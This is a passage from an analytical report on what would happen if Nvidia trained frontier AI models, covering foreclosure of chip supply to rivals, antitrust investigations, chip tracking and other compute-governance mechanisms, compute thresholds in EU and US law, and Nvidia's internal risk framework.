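Nvidia's reported budget for Nemotron would pay to keep the equivalent of about 430,000 H100s running, or roughly 7% of the total if Nvidia joined the five. With that much compute, Nvidia would make the field less concentrated if its models reached the frontier.

To hold a 60% share, Nvidia would have needed about 9.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 2.3 million chips that are each four times as fast as an H100. At $40,000 each, those chips would be worth $92 billion, about 85% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Complete systems, buildings and electricity would make the cost much higher, and Nvidia would have to keep giving up sales to hold its share. Even so, Nvidia is large enough to afford to try.

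### Many developers, one supplier

The effective number does not reflect where developers get their computing power. If all six developers in the 30% example use the same company's chips, there are 5.3 effective developers but only one supplier. That supplier is also one of the six, and its decisions about whom to supply affect the other five developers' shares. Its entry therefore makes the field look more competitive but also gives it a new reason to hold the others back.

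*Nvidia's Investment Boom*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, cites estimates that Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. If Nvidia had 90% and one other company had the rest, the effective number of suppliers would be about 1.2. But the GPU market excludes TPUs and Trainium, so Nvidia's share of it overstates how much frontier developers as a group depend on Nvidia.

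### Withholding chips from rivals

A chip designer with its own frontier model could harm competing AI developers by restricting their access to its chips, which economists call foreclosure. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made a similar argument against Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose processor designs many chip companies license. According to Aguirre, the FTC's main concern was that Nvidia could cut its competitors off from Arm's designs.

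Refusing to sell N chips to a rival developer pays in the short term if

d × G > u × m × P × N

where G is the profit on the business the rival loses, d is the share of that profit that goes to the chip designer, and u is the share of the refused chips that nobody else buys. As before, P is the price of a chip and m is the gross margin.

Suppose Nvidia refuses to sell a developer 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, and the developer loses business worth $4 billion in profit. At a 75% margin, Nvidia gives up $3 billion in profit if it can't sell the chips elsewhere, so it comes out ahead only if it captures more than three-quarters of the lost business. That is very unlikely, since most users would go to other leading developers.

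During a chip shortage, Nvidia loses almost nothing by refusing one customer, because someone else will buy the chips. This is also when the customer has the most trouble finding a replacement. But if another frontier developer buys the chips, it can serve the same users, and Nvidia's models gain little. To gain much, Nvidia would have to restrict several developers at once and have a model good enough to attract their users. Nvidia would gain even less from an open-weight model, because other companies would earn most of the money from running it.

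The developers differ greatly in what else they could use.

| Developer | Alternatives to new Nvidia chips | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own TPUs | Already its main chips |
| Anthropic | TPUs, Trainium, AMD GPUs | It already uses TPUs and Trainium, with much more TPU capacity due from 2027 |
| Meta | TPUs, its own MTIA chips | It has a TPU agreement, but has used MTIA mostly for recommendations |
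| OpenAI | AMD GPUs, Jalapeño | It is only starting to deploy Jalapeño, which isn't designed for training |
| SpaceXAI | Few at present | Probably years, since its main data centres use only Nvidia GPUs |

These alternatives are scarce too, and a company that started designing its own chip now would probably wait about three years for large numbers.

A developer would keep the chips it already had, so losing new supplies would slow it down gradually. A developer that normally doubles its computing power every year would have half as much as planned after a year without new chips. Its software would then improve about 73% as fast with the same labour, according to Tadepalli's rough formula. If all its deliveries came six months late instead, it would have about 71% of the planned computing power, and its software would improve about 86% as fast. A leading developer could lose its lead as a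 result, but it wouldn't go out of business.

A refusal to sell chips would be the easiest for outsiders to notice. A large developer could complain publicly and would probably tell investors why it had missed its plans. Nvidia's accounts might also change, because Nvidia reported that three direct customers brought in 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the half-year to July 2026. But these customers may be server makers or cloud companies, so the accounts wouldn't necessarily show which developer had lost its supply. If Nvidia kept millions of chips for itself, its spending on equipment and electricity would rise sharply.

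Charging one rival more is harder to sustain, since the rival can rent the same chips from a cloud company that paid the normal price. Raising prices for everyone would hurt OpenAI more than Google, but during a shortage it would look like ordinary business. Delaying a rival's orders is the hardest tactic to detect because Nvidia already makes customers wait. An investigator would have to compare delivery times for customers who ordered at about the same time and had their data centers ready.

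Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ* reported in 2024 that US officials were examining whether Nvidia delayed orders from customers who also bought other companies' AI chips, and whether it charged those customers more for networking equipment. Nvidia denied all the allegations. The allegations concern hardware sales, and there is no public evidence that Nvidia has held back chips to help its own models.

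### Whether Nvidia is a passive supplier

AI safety writing often treats Nvidia as something for governments to regulate, or as a tool for controlling who gets chips. Some people in the field consider this a blind spot, arguing that Nvidia has its own interests and unconventional leadership, and that it controls the supply of the most widely available computing power. If developers can copy each other's algorithms and data within weeks, computing power becomes the main constraint. Nvidia could then demand a say in how the most advanced AI is built, or stop selling chips and try to build it first. Some also worry that Nvidia could have hidden access to chips it has already sold.

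One reply is that the largest customers are already reducing their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips or buying from other suppliers. Another is that Nvidia lacks the methods and data to lead, and is too large a public company to make such a dramatic move. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches, and customers can inspect at least some of the software that runs on them.

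The argument is right that Nvidia is an active participant. Nvidia trains models and decides which projects to guarantee and which companies to fund. The weakest step is the assumption that developers can copy algorithms within weeks. Recent progress at Anthropic suggests that private methods matter a lot, and Nvidia doesn't have them. The argument would be much stronger if methods spread more quickly, for example because AI could rediscover them, since the owner of the most computing power would then have a much better chance of leading.

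Nvidia also depends on TSMC, which could delay Nvidia's chips and those of most of its rivals. Governments already pay close attention to TSMC because it is important to national security, but Nvidia allocates far more of the finished hardware than TSMC does.

### Open weights and dependence on Nvidia's hardware

Open weights can spread AI capability because anyone can run a published model, change it and keep using it even if the developer later disappears or changes its terms. In July 2026, 25 companies made this argument to the US government in the open-weights letter. Pragya (2026) reports in *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* that Nvidia announced a $6 billion deal in August with Poolside, a startup that makes AI for coding, to support open AI in the United States. Nvidia has also published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, according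 to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*.

Critics think Nvidia's free products lead people to rely on its hardware. Kirkwood (2025), in *Considering Nvidia's Partnerships Push in Bid for Dominance*, describes a programme that gives startups free access to Nvidia resources, so their engineers become most familiar with its tools. She sees a similar problem in Huang's promotion of "sovereign AI" to governments, the idea that each country should own the AI it depends on. But Huang also tells the US government that the world should build on American technology. A country can own its data centre and model and still need Nvidia for the next generation of chips.

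SOMO claims more broadly that Nvidia's investments steer AI towards methods that need many chips. It counted 283 funding rounds involving Nvidia, in 241 companies, between 2021 and 2025. Mistral, a French developer in which Nvidia has invested three times, reportedly borrowed $830 million to buy more than 13,000 Nvidia chips. This shows that companies Nvidia funds also buy its chips, but OpenAI and Google were building very large models before most of these investments. To support its claim, SOMO would need evidence that Nvidia's money led developers to reject methods that need fewer chips.

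Open weights can also weaken Nvidia's hold on customers, because they let a rival chip designer adapt a model to its own hardware without asking permission, as OpenAI did for Jalapeño. Only the developer and its partners can do this with a closed model.

Nvidia can still keep an advantage by making open models run best on its chips. If a model runs 1.5 times as fast on an Nvidia chip as on a rival's, the rival has to charge a third less for its chip to match the cost per token, even before counting electricity costs. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could add to this advantage. The Indian Express reports that other chip designers use the site to test and improve how models run on their hardware, and may be less willing to rely on it once Nvidia owns it.

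On balance, open weights make users less dependent on AI developers, but users still need chips. How much they depend on Nvidia will vary with how well other companies' software supports the same models.

### Antitrust investigations

Competition authorities on three continents have looked at Nvidia. The table gives the latest reported position of each case.

| Subject | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|
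| Sales practices, investments and acquisitions | US Justice Department | Investigation continuing in November 2026, no lawsuit reported |
| Groq licensing deal | US Justice Department | Investigation under way in September 2026, no finding |
| Hugging Face purchase | US Justice Department | Officials asking questions in October 2026, no decision |
| AI supply chain, including GPUs | European Commission | No formal case against Nvidia in March 2026 |
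| Nvidia's conduct in France | French competition authority | Investigation almost complete in July 2026 |
| Conditions on the purchase of Mellanox | China's market regulator | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, investigation continued |

The main US antitrust investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden. In September 2026 The Indian Express suggested that it had made no progress, but NDTV reported in October that officials were still asking about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether it had pressured customers. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* relays a November report that an antitrust investigation focused on Nvidia was continuing. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness in the separate criminal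 investigations into chip smuggling.

Nvidia's deal with Groq tests whether a company can avoid merger review by licensing a rival's technology and hiring its leaders. Ordinary large mergers trigger an automatic review, but these deals often don't. SOMO found that Nvidia recorded the deal at about $17 billion, nearly two and a half times Groq's last valuation of $6.9 billion. About $14 billion of this was goodwill, which companies can record under US accounting rules only when they acquire a business. Nvidia therefore accounted for the deal much like an acquisition, although competition law has its own tests.

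The Indian Express's *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* reports that the Justice Department has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. If the department finds a violation, it may fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. Nvidia says the law is meant to encourage startups and let inventors and workers pursue their dreams. Groq still sells cloud services, so the deal hasn't left it without a business. But a fine would hardly deter a company that makes more than $60 billion of profit a quarter, and Nvidia already has the technology and people from the deal.

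Officials have more influence over the Hugging Face purchase because Nvidia hasn't completed it. They have asked how Nvidia could use the site to harm rivals, and who Hugging Face's competitors are. Observers also expect European authorities to examine the deal. In the Arm case, regulators acted before Nvidia completed its $40 billion purchase. The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation in October 2021, the FTC sued that December, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

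EU competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said in March 2026 that her officials were examining the whole AI supply chain, according to Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech*. They were already looking at Nvidia's dominance in GPUs. France's investigation of Nvidia is already close to a formal ruling, according to Stanciuc (2026), *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. The French authority had earlier identified dependence on CUDA as a possible source of abuse.

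China's antitrust case against Nvidia is about networking. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, it required Nvidia to give rivals information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of receiving the products itself. Engadget's *Chinese regulators are investigating NVIDIA for potential antitrust violations* (2024) reports that the regulator suspected Nvidia of breaking this condition. According to the same article, the investigation opened soon after new US export controls, so it may be partly a response to them.

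Antitrust law would probably constrain Nvidia least if it stopped selling chips to a rival developer. US courts rarely force even a monopolist to deal with its competitors, and the Supreme Court took a narrow view of any such duty in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004. The Justice Department would have a stronger case if Nvidia sold chips only to customers who also bought its networking equipment or avoided other suppliers. European courts are somewhat more willing to require a dominant company to supply others, but a developer can fall behind within months of losing its supply, and a case can take years.

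## Effects on the governance of computing power and chips

Antitrust cases usually come after a company has harmed its rivals. Governments could act earlier through compute governance, which means overseeing AI development by monitoring or controlling access to chips and computing power. Most methods need information or technology from chip designers, so if Nvidia trained frontier models, it would be helping to oversee its own competitors.

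### Why compute governance relies on chip designers

Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are different because of four properties:

1. They are detectable. Training a large model often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
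2. They are excludable. A chip is a physical object, so a government can stop someone from getting it.
3. They are quantifiable. Anyone with access can count chips and measure how fast they are.
4. They come from very few companies, especially at the design and manufacturing stages.

Governments can use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues describe twelve possible mechanisms, including an international chip registry, reports from cloud companies on large training runs, and limits built into the hardware. They disagree with one another about which would be desirable. They also warn that compute governance could leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and that it could become less effective if better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs.

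The designer is important to nearly all these mechanisms because it knows who bought its chips and decides what information they can report and which operations they can block. A designer that only sells chips may resist controls that reduce its sales, but it has little reason to use controls against a particular developer. A designer with its own frontier model would have a reason to do so, because it would be competing with other developers, and it would also have to account for the chips it used itself.

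### Sales records and customer checks

Chip designers' sales records can help governments investigate export violations. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, for possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of "direct or indirect sales" to the company, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Officials also inspected the company in person. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by June 2025, and the Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

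Sales records don't cover chips that Nvidia keeps. Those chips have no buyer to check, and they need no export licence if they stay in the United States. Chips that Nvidia sells to a cloud company and rents back do appear in the records, but as the cloud company's. Estimates of each developer's computing power based on sales records could therefore miss almost all of Nvidia's. Nvidia's accounts disclose the value of its cloud agreements, but that doesn't show how many chips it is using or what it is using them for.

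An outside auditor could fill this gap by comparing the number of chips that TSMC and the packaging companies make with the number that Nvidia sells or holds in stock. Any chips left over should be in Nvidia's own data centres. Cloud companies could also report how much computing power Nvidia rents from them.

The audit would have to be very accurate. Nvidia would need about 218,000 of the chips assumed in earlier examples to match the research computing OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If all its data-centre revenue, at the October 2026 rate, came from such chips at $40,000 each, it would sell about 10.8 million a year. The 218,000 it kept would be only 2% of the total. Some chips fail testing, and a small error in counting the failures could hide that many chips. Auditors could track each working chip by serial number, but they would need to check that the designer had registered them all.

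### Chips that report their location

Some proposals would have chips report their location after sale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that measures delays. A trusted server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

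maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × t ÷ 2

where t is the time in milliseconds between sending the signal and getting the reply. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away, because the signal would take at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back. A slower reply doesn't prove that someone has smuggled the chip, since a busy network can also cause delays.

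The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require it for advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Chipmakers would also have to report credible signs of diversion to the government. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

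In November the Trump administration discussed the bill with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill, and it is due to be in the final version, which Congress still has to pass. Eastland reports that the measure in the final version would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

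The draft allowed inspections of data centres, statements from companies or signals from the chips. The choice matters because some of these methods rely on companies to tell the truth. Signals are the hardest to evade, and in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found that they were also the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

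The bill would do little to monitor American AI developers, because it covers exported chips. Nvidia or OpenAI could train a frontier model in Texas on chips not subject to location reporting.

### Nvidia's change of position on tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

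In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps data-centre operators monitor their GPUs and can show where they are. On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to answer questions from three House committees, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. The Commerce Department could then audit the chips' identity and location. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery and supports a law to give the new remote-access rules explicit authority.

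Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs, while SpaceXAI's main data centres in Memphis alone have about 780,000.

But Nvidia can get customers to accept tracking by offering preferred access to scarce chips. Before the November announcement, it reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in order to become official partners, a status that brings such access (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Most governments couldn't offer foreign companies anything as attractive. This power would be more worrying if Nvidia used it to collect information about competitors.

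### Monitoring a rival's work

Regulators and competitors would learn much more about what a chip's user is doing from the chip's workload than from its location. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already collects some of this information to help customers find faults. According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the data include how busy each GPU is, how much it uses its memory, how well groups of GPUs exchange data, and short spikes in power use. A program on the customer's servers sends the data to a portal in Nvidia's cloud.

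Anyone who knows the number of chips in a training run, their useful speed and the length of the run can fairly easily estimate its size by multiplying the three. A regulator could use this estimate to check whether a developer had reported a large run. A competitor could use the same data to learn when the run began, how large it was and perhaps when the developer had trouble with it.

There is no evidence that Nvidia uses the data this way. Customers install the program themselves and can inspect its code, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses it. Still, OpenAI would have good reason to object if a law required it to report its workloads through a rival's software and portal.

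An open specification would help by defining what chips report. A regulator or independent body could run the servers that receive the reports, so Nvidia wouldn't need to see the data, and AMD and Google could build the same functions into their chips. But the specification would describe only what a chip is supposed to do. Nvidia would still write the low-level software and would normally certify the cryptographic keys that prove each chip's identity. To be sure that Nvidia's own chips reported accurately, inspectors would have to test randomly chosen chips from its data centres.

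Nvidia could also separate its businesses so that the people who train Nemotron can't see customers' monitoring data. Its new compliance structure doesn't go that far. The company created posts for a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice-president for national security, who all report to Huang, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). CBS News reports that the compliance chief will also report to the board, which has set up a committee on national security and export controls. These arrangements address smuggling, but they don't stop Huang, who also runs Nvidia's model development, from seeing data about a rival's computing.

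Moving the model business into a separate company would give rivals much more protection. But Nvidia gives its models away to increase chip sales, so an independent model company would need another source of income. It would also lose the close collaboration with chip engineers that makes Nemotron cheap to run.

### Limits and pauses on training

Regulators might also want to stop a dangerous training run. Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to do this with hardware. One is to limit how quickly each chip can exchange data with chips outside a small group. The chips could still run models at close to full speed, but a large training run would be very slow because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Another is to make chips work only with a licence that someone can withdraw remotely.

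The Chip Security Act would not let officials disable a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting. His similar idea in 2025 was to prevent chips from starting without the right export licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Nvidia opposes remote shut-off. It wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and pointed out that hospitals, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars use them. The safety argument is reasonable, although a rule could be limited to the large data-centre chips used to train AI. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers would be less willing to buy chips that the US government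 could turn off.

If Nvidia were a frontier developer, its interests would be harder to predict. A limit on the largest training runs would hurt its chip sales, but could also help it if it were behind other developers. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, Nvidia could still use fifteen times as much training compute as it did for Nemotron 3 Ultra, while companies that wanted to exceed the cap could not. A pause might also leave Nvidia with unsold chips, which it could use at little cost in its own permitted research. Its engineers would legitimately need unrestricted chips to test new designs, so Nvidia could have the means to break a rule that it enforced on everyone else.

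One answer is multiparty control, which requires several parties to approve a large training run. For example, Nvidia's chips could accept a licence only if two of three parties had signed it: Nvidia, a regulator and an independent inspector. Nvidia alone then couldn't approve its own run or block a rival's. But Nvidia would also write the software that checks the signatures, so outside experts would need to examine that software and the chips in Nvidia's own laboratories, where engineers could most easily justify switching the checks off.

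A simpler rule could require every developer to report large training runs in advance and let inspectors visit. This would rely less on special hardware, and Nvidia would face the same inspections as everyone else. But inspectors would have to find any data centre a developer failed to declare, so they would still need good records of where chips were, including those Nvidia kept for its own use.

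### Legal thresholds applied to Nemotron

Existing laws impose extra duties on developers based on training compute. The main ones don't distinguish between companies that make chips and companies that buy them, so they already cover a chip designer that trains a model with enough compute.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
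| What counts | Pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes | Broadly as in California |
| Size of company | Any | More duties above $500 million of annual revenue | Developers above $500 million of annual revenue |
| Open-weight models | Exempt from some documentation duties, but only below the threshold | No general exemption | No general exemption |
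| In effect | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

In the EU, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough. California requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. Under the New York law, developers have only 72 hours to report an incident.

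Nvidia easily passes the revenue test because chip sales count, even if its models earn nothing. Whether it passes the compute thresholds depends on the model.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | EU threshold | California and New York threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
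| Hypothetical larger model | 100 billion | 40 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

Nvidia's 2024 model is above the EU's training-compute threshold, but its much better 2026 model is below it, at least by the standard formula. Nvidia has until August 2027 to make the 2024 model comply with the EU rules because it released that model before they took effect.

The figure of 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP for Ultra is too low for legal purposes because it covers only pretraining. Post-training would have to add 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the total to reach the EU threshold of 10^25. Nvidia ran some of Ultra's reinforcement learning on more than 3,000 GPUs. If 3,000 chips each performed 1.6 × 10^15 useful operations a second, they would do that much computing in about eight days. Chips usually work far less efficiently when they generate text, and at a tenth of that speed they would take 82 days. Nvidia also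 trained more than ten specialised teachers for Ultra and generated a great deal of synthetic data, and some of that computing would probably count too. Ultra's total could therefore be closer to the threshold than the pretraining figure is, or even above it.

The thresholds also don't count the computing power that DeepSeek and others used to train the models from which Ultra learned, so a company can get some of the benefits of a much larger training effort without adding much to its own total.

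The hypothetical model is a plausible size for a larger Nemotron 4. It would clearly exceed the EU threshold, so publishing its weights would no longer exempt Nvidia from any of the EU's duties. Below the threshold, a developer that publishes a model under a suitably open licence can skip some technical documentation but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To reach the American threshold by pretraining alone, Nvidia would have to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 167 trillion tokens.

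Nvidia might reach the frontier without crossing the 10^26 FLOP threshold, since most Claude models released in 2026 used less. In that case, the most demanding parts of California's and New York's laws wouldn't apply to it. Legislators could lower the threshold, but the laws would then cover more models that aren't especially capable. They could use capability tests instead, but these are easier to dispute than a count of operations, and developers know the results only after training.

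Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act. A November draft would set minimum safeguards for powerful models but generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

### Nvidia's safety framework and Model Risk Bench

Nvidia thinks compute thresholds are a poor measure of risk, and its own models provide some evidence for that view. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's alternative, which has applied since August 2025. The paper states that Nvidia was not developing frontier models at the time, and defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. By that definition, a new Nvidia model that only equalled OpenAI's best wouldn't count.

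The framework scores each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest of the three scores determines who has to review the model.

| Score | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Object detection, text generation | Engineers document the test results |
| 3 | Molecule discovery, use in healthcare | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic review |
| 4 | An autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment, approved by the head of the business unit |
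| 5 | An autonomous agent that acts without user approval | Detailed assessment, approved by an independent committee |

Nvidia describes *Nemotron 3 Ultra* as ideal for long-running autonomous tasks, so the model should probably score at least 4 under the framework. At that level, the person who approves the model may also want to release it. The framework's example of an independent committee for the highest level is Nvidia's own AI ethics committee, which is independent of the model team but not of the company.

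For each hazard in a detailed assessment, Nvidia then calculates

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Higher scores on the last two mean that the hazard is harder to detect or predict. The maximum is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2), or 64. In one example, the risk of a model spreading disinformation falls from 49 to 5 once Nvidia blocks harmful prompts, limits how often people can use the model and adds a hidden watermark to its output.

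How much the prompt filter and usage limit reduce risk depends heavily on who runs the model, because someone who downloads the weights can leave out both safeguards. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that developers have fewer ways to reduce risk in downloadable models. If a model showed frontier capabilities, Nvidia would at first restrict its weights to essential staff, and as a last resort it could withdraw or delete a model. But it can't recall copies of weights it has already published. The review before release is therefore the most important safeguard, and for now Nvidia does most of it itself.

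Nvidia has also made voluntary promises to governments. In September 2023 it joined the White House commitments, under which companies agreed to test models for security before release and protect unreleased weights. It later joined the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, whose signatories agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. These promises could become burdensome for Nvidia only if it trained much more capable models, so its record so far is weak evidence of whether it would keep them.

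On 1 December 2026 Nvidia published Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing AI models and training them to behave more safely. Tom's Hardware reports that it covers insecure code, harmful behaviour and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. Nvidia developed it with Microsoft and members of an industry alliance that Nvidia started and then moved to the Linux Foundation. The tools are on GitHub, where other developers can examine them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

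Nvidia and Microsoft also wrote a classification of risks that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses in its safety index, which compares open-weight and proprietary models. Artificial Analysis tests whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer legitimate ones. The index is useful, but Nvidia helped decide which risks count when its own models are compared with its competitors'. If the index became a basis for regulation, the classification would need to be written by an organization with no models to sell or promote.

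### Whether one integrated company would be easier to oversee

A company that made its own chips and kept most of them might be easier to oversee than a supplier with thousands of customers. Smugglers often use shell companies that import GPUs legally, relabel them and send them to China. Chips that a company keeps have no resale chain to trace. Alphabet reportedly tracks its TPUs across all its data centres to prevent theft, so it should be able to tell a regulator fairly quickly where they are.

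If chip designers became central developers of advanced AI, inspectors would also have fewer sites to visit. OpenAI's planned Ohio campus could hold about 1.5 million GPUs in nine buildings. If Nvidia sold the same number in lots of 10,000, the chips could end up in 150 data centres in many countries. The number of sites matters because the US Bureau of Industry and Security has very few staff to enforce export rules, according to Transformer.

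The argument is stronger for smuggling than for dangerous research by the company itself. When Nvidia sells chips, the buyer has its own record of the sale, and a competitor that doesn't get its chips can complain. If Nvidia moves chips to its own research team, all the records and most of the witnesses are inside one company. A regulator may also have no legal right to enter the building where the chips are, even if it knows the location.

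Governments might also hesitate to punish a company that much of the economy depends on for computing power. Nvidia already has considerable political influence. In 2025 it led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got a measure giving American customers priority for AI chips removed from the annual defence bill. But that influence has limits, since Congress is now close to passing stricter rules after the controversy over Huang and Megaspeed.

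A company that both designs chips and develops advanced AI would be easier to oversee only if inspectors had the power to enter its data centres, count the chips and examine large training runs. Without that power, governments would know more about Nvidia if it sold its chips than if it kept them.
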